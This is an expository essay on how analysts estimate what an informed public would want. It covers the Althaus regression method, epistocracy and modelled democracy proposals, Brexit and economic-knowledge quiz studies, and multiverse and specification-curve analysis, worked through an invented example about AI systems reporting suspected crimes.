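# Rival definitions and opposed designers in estimating what an informed public would want

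## What an estimate of informed opinion is and where its designer decides

An informed-opinion estimate is a figure for the share of the public that would support an option if the public were informed. Political scientists have calculated such figures since the 1990s. They start from the observations that most people know little about politics and that people who know more tend to answer policy questions differently from people of the same age, income and party who know less. An ordinary poll therefore reflects both what people want and the effects of what they don't know.

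To separate the two, an analyst has to imagine the same public with more knowledge. This imagined change to real people's state is an *idealization*. Nobody can observe its result, because no fully informed British public exists to be polled. The analyst has to construct the answer by deciding what "informed" means, whom to ask and how to calculate the estimate. A complete set of these choices is a *specification*, and the materials used to carry it out (the quiz, the survey questions, any briefing text) are its *instrument*. Careful analysts who use different specifications can easily arrive at different figures.

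### The regression method

The best-known way to estimate informed opinion comes from the political scientist Scott Althaus (2003), in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*. As the philosopher Ahlstrom-Vij (2022) recounts in *The case for modelled democracy*, Althaus had considered two more obvious approaches and found fault with both. The first is to ask hard questions, discard everyone who says "don't know", and count the rest. The people who remain may be informed, but they come disproportionately from certain groups. The second is a deliberative poll, a format associated with James Fishkin, in which a representative sample answers the same questions before and after receiving good information. Althaus doubted that a couple of days could give anyone the store of knowledge and the habits of thought that an informed person brings to new information.

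His alternative is to leave people as they are and do the informing in a statistical model. It takes four steps.

1. Survey a sample of people on their policy preferences, their demographics and their political knowledge, using a short factual quiz for the last.
2. Fit an equation that predicts each person's answer to a policy question: P(support) = logistic(a + b × knowledge + c × demographics). The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. The coefficient b captures how support varies with knowledge among people who are otherwise alike, and c stands for a whole list of coefficients, one for each demographic trait.
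3. Set everyone's knowledge score to the maximum, change nothing else, and calculate each person's probability again.
4. Average the new probabilities. The average is the informed-opinion estimate, and its distance from the support people actually reported is the *information effect*.

Suppose the quiz has five items, b is 0.5 per correct answer, and three people who got two, four and five items right each start with a 40% probability of supporting a policy. Setting everyone's score to five raises the first person's probability to 75% and the second's to 52%, and leaves the third's at 40%. Average support rises from 40% to 56%, an information effect of 16 points.

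The method compares more and less informed people with the same profile. It assumes that a person who learned more would come to resemble the better informed people of that profile, rather than the best informed people overall. The estimate depends on this assumption because it uses differences between people in the survey to infer how each person's opinions would change.

Ahlstrom-Vij reports that Althaus found an average collective shift of 6.5 percentage points and an average individual shift of 12.8 points across all his survey questions. The individual figure is presumably larger because people move in opposite directions and their shifts cancel out in the total. This cannot happen if b is the same for everyone, as in the formula above, but it can if the analyst lets the effect of knowledge vary between groups. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib in 2008, gives the example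 that knowledge might make the rich more pro-market and the poor more pro-government.

A shift of 6.5 points was enough to change the collective preference on nearly half of the questions that Althaus classed as about governance. His informed public was less conservative than the real one on social, environmental and equal rights issues, and more conservative on morality and the proper limits of government. Full information seems less likely to change election results. Larry Bartels modelled six US presidential elections with fully informed voters and found the same winner every time. Henrik Oscarsson did the same for six Swedish elections with eight main parties and found that the result would probably have differed in two. Caplan summarises the literature as showing that an informed public would be more libertarian than the actual one, and says openly that he likes both this answer and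 the method.

### Proposals to act on the figure

Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, has proposed using such estimates to govern, not just to measure opinion. He defends *epistocracy*, a family of systems that tie political power to knowledge in some way. His 2016 book *Against Democracy* includes a version called "government by simulated oracle", which he also outlined in the Los Angeles Times (2016). Every citizen votes, states policy preferences, takes a test of basic political knowledge and discloses demographic information. Brennan writes that any statistician could then calculate what a demographically identical but better informed public would support, and the government might enact that instead of what people said they wanted.

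This idea is also called *enlightened preference voting*. In his post *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020), Brennan proposes a safeguard in which the government would publish the raw voting data so that newspapers and political scientists could check the calculation. He told an interviewer for Georgetown University that he expects this form of epistocracy to outperform democracy, but to work best where democracy already works best.

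The safeguard helps, but less than it seems to. A newspaper can catch arithmetic mistakes by rerunning the government's formula, but if it holds a different list of traits constant, it will get a different number. Neither the post nor the newspaper article gives a rule for choosing between them.

Ahlstrom-Vij calls his version *modelled democracy*. It keeps the universal franchise but replaces ballots with long face-to-face interviews and runs everyone's input through an Althaus-style model. He thinks Brennan is wrong to classify the idea as epistocracy, because people's real preferences are those they would have if informed, and a government that follows them is still following the people. He presents the paper as a pilot study and illustrates the idea with a model in which informed British voters lean further towards Remain in the 2016 EU referendum. Much of the rest of the paper discusses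 whether such a system could be legitimate.

A newer approach uses AI for the modelling. An analyst prompts a language model to answer as a described citizen would, or has several such simulated citizens debate, and records the result. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) explain that this appeals to policymakers because it could give them a cheap preview of a process that is costly to run with real people, though their own tests suggest that the preview is unreliable. Simulated deliberation has already been proposed for democratic consultation, according to *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), and simulated survey respondents are entering academic and commercial use.

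Some researchers would use the same technique to decide how AI systems should behave. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) simulated a citizens' assembly, a body of ordinary citizens who study a question before they vote. They built the assembly from profiles based on census data, then altered a language model's preferences to match the assembly's. They report that the change reduced the model's political biases and carried over to new scenarios. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) recommends treating AI-generated snapshots of collective opinion as a compass that indicates possible directions, not as a fixed point that dictates one course.

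### The choices behind the figure

Whether the estimate uses a regression or a language model, its designer faces the same six choices: which facts count, how much knowledge is enough, what to hold fixed about each person, whose answers to include, how to word the question, and how to combine the results.

Althaus measures political knowledge with civics-quiz questions. Typical American questions are about what office a named person holds, which party has the majority in each house of Congress, or how the federal deficit has changed. *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* quotes a much more demanding definition from the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, for whom people's interests lie in what they would prefer with perfect information, including what they would know "if they had a chance to live out the consequences of each choice", which no quiz measures. Ahlstrom-Vij defends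 the quiz by pointing out that people who know a lot about one area of politics tend to know a lot about others. Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter, whose scales most of this work builds on, also found that scales with different items perform about equally well. This is a good answer to the worry that two general quizzes would rank people very differently, but a weaker one when a policy depends on particular facts, since a person can know the name of the Speaker of the House and have no idea what a carbon tax would cost.

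Designers usually set the bar for enough knowledge at the maximum score. This is convenient, but how much people must know to reach it depends on the quiz. Ahlstrom-Vij started with six knowledge items and dropped two as too easy, so the top score in his referendum model means four correct answers. The estimate also depends on whether the bar is set below the maximum. In the invented example above, if the analyst sets it at four correct answers instead of five and leaves anyone above it unchanged, the information effect falls from 16 points to 8.

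Deciding what to hold constant is partly deciding what makes someone the same person. Althaus holds constant education, income, age, party, race, gender, religion, occupation, union membership and several other traits. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that if an analyst held nothing constant, the model would give the average effect of information on everybody, which is little guide to what you in particular would want. Holding all of a person's attitudes constant would rule out in advance any change that information could make. Many defensible lists lie between these extremes.

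The designer also decides whom to include in the sample. The British survey behind the referendum model covered 2,194 people, but Ahlstrom-Vij analysed only the 1,467 who had given complete answers to everything the model needed. Dropping the others is routine, but it lowered Remain's share before the modelling began, from 50.3% among everyone in the survey who reported a vote to 49.4% in the analysed sample. This is presumably because the people with gaps in their answers voted a little differently. An analyst can also count non-voters or leave them out, and one who simulates citizens has to decide which citizens to describe.

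These proposals pay too little attention to wording. In *Let's Keep Democracy*, Brennan lists framing effects among the failings of voters, who will change their answer when a single word in the question is replaced by a synonym. He means this as a criticism of democracy, but it also applies to the simulated oracle, which relies on answers to survey questions. The regression adjusts for respondents' knowledge but not for question wording. Better informed people may be less easily swayed by wording, but the model does not test this.

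Finally, the analyst must combine the predictions into one result. Averaging them assumes that every informed person would vote. Ahlstrom-Vij calls this assumption not completely unreasonable, but he also fits a version that predicts informed abstention. Where analysts disagree about the right model, he suggests averaging the outputs of all the reasonable ones, which still requires someone to decide which models are reasonable.

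### Discretion, error, bias and manipulation

*Designer discretion* is the freedom to make a choice that neither evidence nor an agreed rule settles and that can change the result. Ahlstrom-Vij gives an example. He thinks an informed-opinion model should not hold people's authoritarian leanings constant, because becoming informed may affect whether and how those leanings show up in their politics. But he grants that a reasonable analyst might hold them constant, and when he does so, his estimate changes. Evidence about how well authoritarianism predicts votes does not settle the choice, because the disagreement is over which imagined person to ask.

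An error is different, because there is a right answer and the analyst missed it. The referendum model codes Remain as 1 and Leave as 0. An analyst who swapped the codes would get a wrong figure, and would agree it was wrong once someone pointed it out. Brennan's published data would expose this kind of error.

Bias is a systematic deviation from the quantity the analyst wants to estimate, whether or not anyone intended it. Caplan gives the example of reverse causation in his Econlib post. People who know a lot about reptiles buy more of them, but they probably liked reptiles before they learned about them. He thinks the problem is smaller in politics, though he allows that people who follow politics closely may favour public broadcasting because they enjoy its programmes. A model that attributes their support to their quiz scores will exaggerate how information would affect everyone else.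 Better data could in principle reveal that exaggeration, but no data can show whether a person needs four correct answers or five to count as informed.

Manipulation is choosing a specification for the sake of its result. In the Los Angeles Times, Brennan raises the possibility that parties could rig the political exam for their own benefit, and suggests either adopting a widely accepted test, such as the American citizenship exam, or letting voters choose the exam democratically. Both suggestions would constrain the choice of facts but leave the other five choices open. Manipulation is hard to spot when the designer has wide discretion, because a manipulator can give a respectable reason for every decision. Two honest analysts can differ as much as an honest one and a dishonest one, so a reader who sees a single figure can't tell whether it was manipulated.

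Three remedies address the designer's discretion directly. Analysts can produce estimates under several rival definitions of "informed" instead of relying on one. They can report how much the conclusion changes between specifications and which choices change it. People who expect opposite results can also design the instrument together and commit to a test and to predictions before seeing the data.

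## Running several definitions of "informed" side by side

To run several definitions side by side, an analyst estimates informed opinion once under each definition and publishes all the estimates. Each definition specifies a test of knowledge, the score that counts as knowing enough, and the traits that a person keeps while becoming informed. Every run uses the same survey respondents, the same wording of the policy question and the same method of adding up the predictions, so any difference between the estimates must come from the definitions.

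If a critic suspects that the official quiz favours one side, running several definitions lets the government show what the result would have been under the critic's quiz. The designer can no longer keep quiet about the results that other choices would have produced. How much this helps depends on who chooses the definitions and how those definitions differ.

### Rival measures and rival idealizations

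Suppose two analysts both want to know what the British public would think if everyone understood how Parliament and the parties work. One writes five quiz questions and the other writes five different ones. The two quizzes are rival measures of the same idealization, so if the analysts' estimates are 6 points apart, at least one is wrong. They can find out which by using longer quizzes, surveying more respondents, and checking against other signs of political knowledge. Averaging the two estimates is also reasonable, as one might average the readings of two thermometers in the same room.

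Suppose one analyst imagines a public that knows how Parliament works, and another imagines a public that knows what a particular bill would cost. Even if both measured perfectly, they could get different figures because they are working from rival idealizations of the public. More data would not bring the figures together, and their average would not be the opinion of either public.

Political scientists have described several idealizations that a designer could choose from. Barabas, Jerit and colleagues (2014) sort knowledge questions along two dimensions. The fact in question can be general or specific to a policy, and it can be "static", such as how a law gets passed, or "surveillance", which people have to follow the news to know. Different people do well on the four resulting kinds of question. Education is associated with knowledge mainly for general facts about government, while knowledge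 of current policy debates depends more on media coverage. A designer who picks one kind of question therefore also picks which people serve as the model's examples of the informed.

Being informed may also require confidence in what one knows. In *Misinformedness about the European Union*, Partheymüller, Kritzinger and Plescia (2022) count people as well informed only if they are both accurate and confident. They asked 16,523 people in eight EU countries five questions about the EU and how certain they were of each answer. Accuracy and confidence correlated at just 0.34, so many people had one without the other. In a hypothetical referendum on leaving the EU, a one-unit rise in confidence went with about a 2-point higher chance of choosing Remain among the most accurate respondents, and about a 3.5-point higher chance of choosing Leave among the least accurate. Unconfident people were more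 likely to be undecided or to say they wouldn't vote, however accurate they were. If an analyst raises everyone's confidence as well as their accuracy, the resulting public would probably include fewer undecided people than if the analyst raised accuracy alone.

Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, came close to directly testing two definitions side by side by applying the regression method and the deliberative poll to the same respondents. The regression estimates what people would think if they knew more facts, while the poll measures what people think after being given good information. Sturgis found broadly similar estimates and took this as some support for both methods. Their agreement is better evidence than agreement between two similar quizzes, because the methods share few flaws. But individual changes largely cancelled out, so most shifts in collective opinion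 were modest, and two estimates that both stay close to reported opinion must also be close to each other. The useful comparison is on the significant minority of issues where opinion moved a lot, because those are where a government would act differently.

### The informed EU referendum

Ahlstrom-Vij's model of the 2016 referendum is a partial example of this approach. Of the 1,467 people he analysed from the 2017 British Election Study, 49.4% reported voting Remain. He then set everyone's knowledge to the top score in three models that differ only in what they hold constant.

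| Model | Informed support for Remain | Information effect |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | 54.5% | +5.1 points |
| Without party identity and union membership | 55.7% | +6.3 points |
| With authoritarianism added | 51.9% | +2.5 points |

The more traits the model holds fixed, the less information can change a person's vote. In the main model, a Conservative who learns more about politics remains a Conservative. Without party identity in the model, the informed version of that person may have moved to another party, and the effect grows by 1.2 points. The third model also fixes the person's score on an authoritarianism scale, and the effect is half that in the main model. Ahlstrom-Vij built that scale from survey items about young people's respect for traditional British values, the death penalty and stiffer sentences. These items are close to political opinions themselves, so it isn't surprising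 that fixing them leaves less for information to change.

Ahlstrom-Vij points out that all three models turn a narrow Leave majority in the sample into a Remain majority, with an average information effect of 4.7 points by his calculation. He proposes combining all the reasonable models into an ensemble and using their average output to decide the outcome. He would include even the authoritarianism model, despite his doubts about it.

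The three referendum models average about 54% for Remain, but none of the imagined publics supports Remain at that level, so it is hard to say whose opinion the average represents. The models are rival idealizations because they make different assumptions about which traits a person must keep to remain the same person. One describes people who learn more and keep their party, and another describes people who learn more and may leave it. The average could still be defensible as a hedge for a government that doesn't know which of these publics it ought to obey, but it would then be a rule for making decisions under disagreement and would need its own defence as one. The rule would also have to cope with people who add models to move the average.

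A bigger limitation is that the check never varied the definition of knowledge. All three models use the same score, which Ahlstrom-Vij calculated from four quiz items, and raise everyone to the same maximum. His version with informed abstention, which put Remain at 55%, also used that score. If people who do well on those four items lean towards Remain for a reason other than knowledge that the controls don't capture, every model's estimate of the effect of information will include that leaning. The results would then be consistent across models but all wrong in the same direction. The check is good evidence that the direction of the result doesn't depend on those particular controls, but it doesn't show what would happen with a different quiz.

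### Whether the choice of quiz matters

Ahlstrom-Vij replies to this with the same argument he uses to defend civics quizzes, that knowledge scales made of different items behave alike. He cites Delli Carpini and Keeter, who concluded that designers of general political knowledge scales "need not be overly concerned with the mix of specific topics". If two quizzes identify much the same people as informed, swapping one for the other should hardly matter.

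He extends the argument in a later article (Ahlstrom-Vij 2024, in *Political Knowledge*). The political scientist Arthur Lupia had complained that quiz questions reflect the worldview of a select group of academics, journalists and political insiders, and that nobody has shown voters need the answers. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that a question only has to indicate whether someone is informed, as a symptom can indicate an illness, even if voters don't need to know the answer. You can vote competently without knowing that the Liberal Democrats favour proportional representation, but people who follow politics usually do know it.

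This is a good answer if the aim is to find out who knows a lot about politics. An informed-opinion estimate also depends on how the quiz score relates to support for the policy, because the model attributes to knowledge any difference in opinion that goes with the score among people with the same profile. The evidence that different scales behave alike doesn't cover that relationship, since researchers validated the scales against things like interviewers' ratings of how informed people seemed, how much people took part in politics, and how many opinions they had. Two quizzes can be equally good at predicting how many opinions someone has, yet high scores on each can go with different opinions.

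A high correlation between the quizzes doesn't rule this out. Suppose that scores on quizzes A and B correlate at 0.8, which most researchers would take as a sign that they measure nearly the same thing, and that scores on A correlate with support for some policy at +0.1. The correlation between B and support must then lie in the range

r(A,B) × r(A,S) ± √[(1 − r(A,B)²) × (1 − r(A,S)²)]

where S is support. With these numbers, the range runs from −0.52 to +0.68. So B could easily correlate with support at −0.1.

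Even correlations as small as +0.1 and −0.1 can change a majority. When about half of people support a policy, a correlation of 0.1 means that support rises by about 5 points for each standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average) of the quiz score. If a full score is 1.2 standard deviations above the average, moving everyone up to it adds 6 points to support with quiz A and subtracts 6 with quiz B, so reported support of 49% becomes 55% or 43%. This ignores demographic controls, which would change the numbers but not the reasoning.

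This does not show that such reversals are common. For the correlations to be +0.1 and −0.1, the gap between a person's two scores has to correlate with support at about 0.32, so people who do better on A than on B must be noticeably keener on the policy. If the quizzes correlated at 0.95, the figure would have to be 0.63, which is much less likely. Ahlstrom-Vij's reply is therefore stronger the more closely the two quizzes correlate. Several studies bear on whether real quizzes differ in a way that would produce reversals.

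Some of the evidence favours him. In the later article, Ahlstrom-Vij estimated the referendum again from a 2019 wave of the British Election Study, with more than 30,000 respondents and a quiz of six true-or-false questions. He compared people with perfect scores to everyone else, holding gender, age, income, ethnicity and education constant. Estimated support for Remain rose by 4.3 points. This matches his first estimate in direction and roughly in size, but the two quizzes may share questions, so it is only weak evidence that the choice of quiz doesn't matter. Partheymüller and colleagues also tested their own quiz by removing the two questions that might flatter the EU, about how the Commission's president is approved and how much of the budget goes on administration. They report that their substantive results didn't change.

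The size of the referendum effect is less certain than its direction. When Ahlstrom-Vij removed 431 respondents whose votes fitted the model especially badly, the effect grew from 4.3 points to 6.54. Since routine data cleaning moved the estimate by more than 2 points, it is hard to say how much of any difference between the 2017 and 2019 estimates comes from the quiz. Even if the questions differed, he built both quizzes in much the same way, by keeping four of six general knowledge items. He wanted items consistent enough with each other to measure a single trait, which is good practice for a test of general knowledge. But this filter tends to remove questions whose answers follow a different pattern from the rest, and these are likely to include questions about a particular policy.

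Quizzes about the policy itself give less reassuring results. *Are Leave Voters Less Knowledgeable About The EU Than Remain Voters?* (Carl, 2018) describes a 15-item quiz about the EU that Carl and two colleagues gave to a representative British sample. Nine items were neutral, such as whether a given country is a member. The other six had correct answers that suited one side. For example, it suited Leave that Britain could not sign its own free trade deals while it was a member, and it suited Remain that no more than a tenth of government spending went to the EU. Each side did better on the items that suited it. Older, better educated and more politically interested people did clearly better on the neutral items, but these traits were only weakly related to scores on the other six.

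In *Leave and Remain voters' knowledge of the EU*, Carl, Richards and Heath report that Leave and Remain voters had the same average score overall, both before and after controlling for other characteristics. They were comparing levels of knowledge, not estimating informed opinion. But if Leave and Remain voters with the same profile know equally much, knowledge does little to predict how people with that profile vote. An estimate of informed opinion that used this quiz would probably find almost no information effect, whereas Ahlstrom-Vij found an effect of 5 points with a general quiz.

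Another quiz might have found a larger effect than Carl's. He discusses a separate study of Brexit misperceptions, which found Leave voters less accurate on most of the subjects it covered. It included questions on whether European immigration had increased crime, damaged healthcare or raised unemployment among low-skilled workers, and scored "no" as correct each time, based on an official report. Carl points out that the same report says European migrants were more likely to receive a caution or conviction than their share of the population would suggest, probably because they tend to be young and male. Whether "no" is the right answer on crime therefore depends on whether the question is about the effect before or after adjusting for age and sex. The two studies used different polling companies at different times of year, so the items may not explain all of the disagreement. A proper side-by-side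 comparison gives every quiz to the same people to avoid this problem.

An American case comes closer to a controlled comparison. In a 2008 survey of 4,835 adults, the economist Daniel Klein and Zeljka Buturovic, a researcher at the polling firm Zogby, used eight questions to measure what they called economic enlightenment. Progressives and liberals did much worse than conservatives and libertarians. Gonzalez, writing for the James Madison Institute, reports that libertarians averaged 1.38 wrong answers and the very conservative 1.30. Critics objected that the questions mostly challenged left-wing positions. But Buturovic had designed the survey for other purposes, according to Econ Journal Watch's *New Buturovic-Klein Survey on Economic Enlightenment, Results Coming May 2011*, so there was no need to suspect anyone of rigging the test.

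So the researchers ran a new survey with the original eight questions and nine more that challenged conservative or libertarian positions. One new item was the claim that when two people complete a voluntary transaction, both necessarily come away better off. On the nine new questions, progressives got an average of 2.00 wrong, libertarians 3.82 and the very conservative 4.57, according to Reason's *It's Confirmation Bias All the Way Down*. In *Economic Enlightenment Revisited*, Buturovic and Klein (2011) concluded that the results from all 17 questions undid their earlier evidence that the left did worse, because every group tended to do relatively badly on questions that challenged its positions. In his retraction, quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review, Klein attributed the pattern to "myside bias".

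Holding party or ideology constant in an informed-opinion estimate would reduce this problem but not remove it. The model would compare progressives with other progressives, but the progressives who do best on the first eight questions are probably those most sympathetic to markets. The model would then use their views to estimate what other progressives would think if they knew more economics.

The remaining evidence concerns facts that general quizzes leave out. Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, used surveys and randomized experiments to study knowledge of policy-specific facts, such as whether crime is rising or how much of the federal budget goes to foreign aid. He found that ignorance of these facts leads many Americans to hold views they wouldn't otherwise hold, and that measures of general knowledge don't adequately capture the effect. Because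 the experiments gave the facts to people chosen at random, differences in interest or personality can't explain the result.

These studies suggest that Ahlstrom-Vij is right about rival measures but wrong about rival idealizations. One general civics quiz will probably do about as well as another. But a quiz about the policy in dispute can give a different answer from a civics quiz, and two quizzes about that policy can differ from each other if their authors favour different facts. Running two civics quizzes side by side would therefore do little to test the definition of "informed."

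### An invented example

Suppose a government is deciding whether AI systems should report users they suspect of crimes. The numbers that follow are invented. In an ordinary poll, 49% of the public supports reporting. Supporters write one knowledge test and opponents write another, and the same respondents take both.

The supporters' test, A, includes questions about which professions already have a duty to report suspected crimes and what kinds of crime people have planned with the help of AI systems. The opponents' test, B, includes questions about false alarms and what the police may do with a report. One question on B is what share of flagged conversations are innocent if the detector is right 99% of the time and one conversation in 10,000 involves a crime. The answer is about 99%. Both camps agree on the correct answer to every question on both tests.

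The analyst estimates informed support with each test, using two thresholds. The first raises everyone to a full score. The second raises only people below the 80th percentile, the score that four-fifths of respondents do not exceed, and brings them up to it. The analyst runs each version once with party identity left out of the model and once with it held fixed, which makes eight estimates.

| Test and threshold | Party identity left out | Party identity held fixed |
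|---|---|---|
| A, full score | 56% | 54% |
| A, 80th percentile | 55% | 53% |
| B, full score | 45% | 47% |
| B, 80th percentile | 46% | 48% |

Changing the threshold moves the estimate by 1 point in every pair. Holding party identity fixed moves it by 2 points and always brings it closer to the reported 49%, as it did in the referendum model. Changing the test moves the estimate by between 5 and 11 points. It is also the only choice that changes which side has the majority, since all four estimates with test A are above 50% and all four with test B are below.

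If the supporters had run the analysis alone and checked it by varying the controls and the threshold, they would have got 56, 54, 55 and 53, and could honestly have called the result robust. The opponents would have got 45, 47, 46 and 48, and could have said the same. Each camp would have done a careful check of the kind Ahlstrom-Vij did, without learning that its own quiz determined the outcome.

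The meaning of the eight figures depends on what the camps claim their tests measure. If both say they are measuring basic knowledge of the subject, A and B are rival measures, and a gap this large shows that at least one of them is poor. It seems more natural to treat them as rival idealizations, with test A describing a public that understands the case for reporting and test B describing one that understands its dangers. Neither camp could easily argue that the public should understand only one of the two.

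The next step is to estimate what people would want if they knew both sets of facts. The analyst can put both scores into one model and raise everyone to the top of both. The joint model estimates the effect of each kind of knowledge among people who have the same amount of the other, which averaging the eight estimates does not do. With the correlations used earlier (0.8 between the tests, and +0.1 and −0.1 with support), the two effects would be equal and opposite, and support would stay at 49%. In other cases one effect could outweigh the other. The joint estimate would be less precise than either of the originals, because separating the effects depends on people who do well on one test and badly on the other, and there are few of them when the tests correlate at 0.8.

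Anyone designing a combined test also has to decide how many facts each side contributes. Buturovic and Klein ended up near balance, and Carl lists equal numbers of items convenient to each side as one option for a subject like Brexit. But Carl warns that balance can mislead, because it gives both sides the same chance to do well even if one knows less. The alternative is to ask enough questions to cover everything relevant, which is expensive and sometimes impossible. His example is the long-term value of national sovereignty, which mattered to many Leave voters but can't be turned into a true-or-false question. For AI systems that report crimes, the value of talking to a machine in private would be about as hard to test.

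## Reporting how the answer varies and deciding from a spread

Suppose a minister has to decide whether AI systems should report users they suspect of crimes, and receives the eight invented estimates from the last section. They range from 45% to 56% support and average 50.5%, and four of the eight are above half. These summary figures don't explain why the estimates differ. The minister also needs a *sensitivity report*, which shows how the result varies across specifications and which choices change it. With a good report, the minister still needs a rule for turning eight figures into one decision, and people can dispute that rule as easily as the definitions.

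### From extreme bounds to specification curves

The economist Edward Leamer complained in 1983 that his colleagues ran many regressions and published the ones they liked. In his remedy, *extreme bounds analysis*, an analyst lists the control variables one might reasonably include or leave out, tries the different combinations, and publishes the highest and lowest estimates. According to Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson's *Specification Curve* (2015), this approach counted a relationship as robust only if it was statistically significant in every model. Leamer's verdict that "a fragile inference is not worth taking seriously" opens *The Many Worlds of Analysis*, a textbook chapter on later versions of the idea.

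In his own example, Leamer used data on murder rates in American states in 1950 to ask whether executions deter murder. He analysed the data as five imaginary researchers with different political and theoretical leanings, who disagreed about which variables had to stay in the model. Executions reduced murders in every estimate for two of them, a right-winger and a believer in rational criminals, but the range of estimates for each of the other three included zero.

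The test is very strict, because one odd model can lead it to reject a finding that thousands of others support. In 1997 the economist Xavier Sala-i-Martin proposed a less strict version, in which a relationship is robust if a weighted average of the test statistics from all the models is significant. By Leamer's standard, the eight estimates support neither side, since the bounds are 45% and 56%. But the bounds would be the same if the other six estimates were all 46% or all 55%, and they don't show which choice produced the extremes.

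Extreme bounds analysis varies the control variables. In 2016 Sara Steegen and three colleagues applied the same idea to earlier choices, such as which respondents to exclude and how to group their answers. They named the method *multiverse analysis* in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. The analyst lists the reasonable options for each choice, runs every sensible combination, and shows all the results.

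They tried it on research that linked women's fertility at different points in the menstrual cycle to their religiosity and politics, with opposite effects for single women and women in relationships. In the first of two samples, the original analysis of religiosity gave a significant result, but only 7 of the 120 reasonable combinations did. In the second sample, 88 of 210 did. A grid of all the results showed that a lot depended on how the analyst classified women who had chosen the answer "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe someone single or in a relationship. Future researchers can fix that by writing a clearer question. Clearer wording would also fix an ambiguous item in a knowledge quiz, but it wouldn't resolve a disagreement about what the public ought to know.

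The eight-cell table is a small multiverse, with two options for each of three choices. Three options for each of the six choices behind an informed-opinion estimate would give 729 specifications, and the largest multiverse mentioned in *The Many Worlds of Analysis* took more than nine billion regressions.

Nobody can take in a table of that size. Simonsohn and colleagues addressed this with the *specification curve*, circulated in 2015 and published in 2020. The analyst lists all the reasonable specifications, leaving out redundant ones, and plots the estimates from lowest to highest. Rows of dots underneath mark the choices behind each estimate. The analyst then tests statistically whether the results as a group are compatible with no effect.

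Simonsohn and colleagues' main example was a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because they sound less threatening. Four published replies had objected to different parts of the analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues identified 1,728 reasonable specifications, with estimates from about 1 fewer death to 12 more, and only 37 were statistically significant. Readers could judge the claim without settling the dispute over how to treat storm damage, because even if they accepted the original study's position on that, changing almost any arbitrary choice would make the effect lose its significance.

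On a specification curve of the eight invented estimates, the row for the knowledge test would show B under the four lowest estimates and A under the four highest. The row for party identity would show that it was held fixed in the four middle estimates and left out of the two at each end. A reader could quickly see that the choice of knowledge test decides the majority.

The statistical test at the end is less useful here, because it only concerns whether information has any effect. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a current guide to these methods, describes one version that uses the median effect. In the example, the effects run from +4 to +7 points with test A and from −4 to −1 with test B, so the median is +1.5. An analyst could easily conclude that information hardly matters, when one kind of knowledge raises support and the other lowers it.

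### Tracing the spread to particular choices

*The Many Worlds of Analysis* uses the term *model influence* for how much each choice affects the results. One way to measure it is to divide up the variance, which is the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean. In the example, the variance is 17.25. The four estimates with test A average 54.5% and the four with test B average 46.5%. Both averages are 4 points from the overall mean of 50.5%, so the choice of test accounts for 4² = 16 of the 17.25.

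| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | 16 | 93% |
| Party identity, with opposite effects for the two tests | 1 | 6% |
| Threshold, with opposite effects for the two tests | 0.25 | 1% |

Party identity shifts the estimates by 2 points in opposite directions for the two tests, so its average effect is zero. The threshold's effects also cancel out, but they are smaller. Reporting only the average effect of each choice would therefore hide the influence of party identity, which changes every estimate.

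These shares also depend on what the analyst chose to vary. If the supporters ran only test A, the variance of their four estimates would be 1.25, and party identity would account for 80% of it. They could truthfully report that party identity is the choice that matters most.

Variance also doesn't show whether a choice moves support across the 50% line. A choice that moves support from 60% to 75% changes the figure a lot without changing which side has the majority. A sensitivity report for a government should therefore list separately the choices that change the winning side. With eight estimates, anyone can find these by eye. For much larger multiverses, Short and colleagues suggest ranking the choices with machine-learning methods such as random forests, though they warn that the output can be hard to interpret. That would be a serious drawback in a report that citizens are supposed to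 be able to check.

None of this includes ordinary sampling error. With 1,500 respondents, a simple percentage near 50% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, and an estimate of what respondents would say if they all had a full score would usually have a wider one. So the 48% and the 53% may both be too close to 50% to show which side has a majority. A good report gives a margin for each estimate as well as the spread between them.

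### Critique, persuasion and inference

People publish multiverses for different reasons, and a spread that serves one purpose can be useless for another. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman distinguish three uses: criticising a result, persuading readers to accept one, and working out what is true. Gelman was one of Steegen's co-authors, and the paper is partly an attempt to reduce enthusiasm for a method he helped introduce.

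They are most comfortable with critique. If the supporters published only their 56%, an opponent could run the other seven specifications and show that an equally careful analyst might have reported 45%. The opponent would only need to show that the supporters could plausibly have run those seven, not that any of them is correct or that they all answer the same question. But this kind of multiverse is tailored to one set of authors. Where they could, Steegen and colleagues took their options from earlier papers by the researchers they were criticising. That is a sensible way to find out what those researchers might have done, but it reveals little about fertility and politics. The minister would learn not to trust the 56% but would still have no estimate.

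Reporting many analyses persuades readers when nearly all the results agree. In 2017, Rohrer used a specification curve to study whether birth order affects narrow personality traits such as risk taking. For almost every trait, the vast majority of specifications showed no significant difference, so readers could accept the conclusion whichever analysis they preferred. Ahlstrom-Vij's three referendum models persuade in the same way, but only about the choice of control variables. The approach fails when readers reject the list of specifications, as happened in a dispute over teenagers and digital technology. Researchers can also quietly leave out a multiverse analysis that doesn't support them. The eight invented estimates would not persuade either camp.

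Inference causes the most trouble because it requires every specification to estimate the same quantity, called the *estimand*. When the estimands differ, some of the variation in the answers comes from asking different questions. Rohrer and colleagues describe the sociologist Katrin Auspurg's reanalysis of a set of political science multiverses that had shown very large variation. Once she settled on a clear estimand, many of the models were no longer justified, and those models had produced much of the variation.

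The eight-cell table has this problem because its two tests describe differently informed publics, so the range of 45% to 56% mixes uncertainty about the answer with disagreement about the question. Short and colleagues mention one solution, which is to run a separate multiverse for each estimand. That gives 53% to 56% for the public that understands the case for reporting, and 45% to 48% for the public that understands its dangers. The minister learns more from the two narrow ranges than from the wide one, including that further work on thresholds and controls would waste money. The open question is which facts the public should know, and the budget would be better spent on a joint model that raises both scores.

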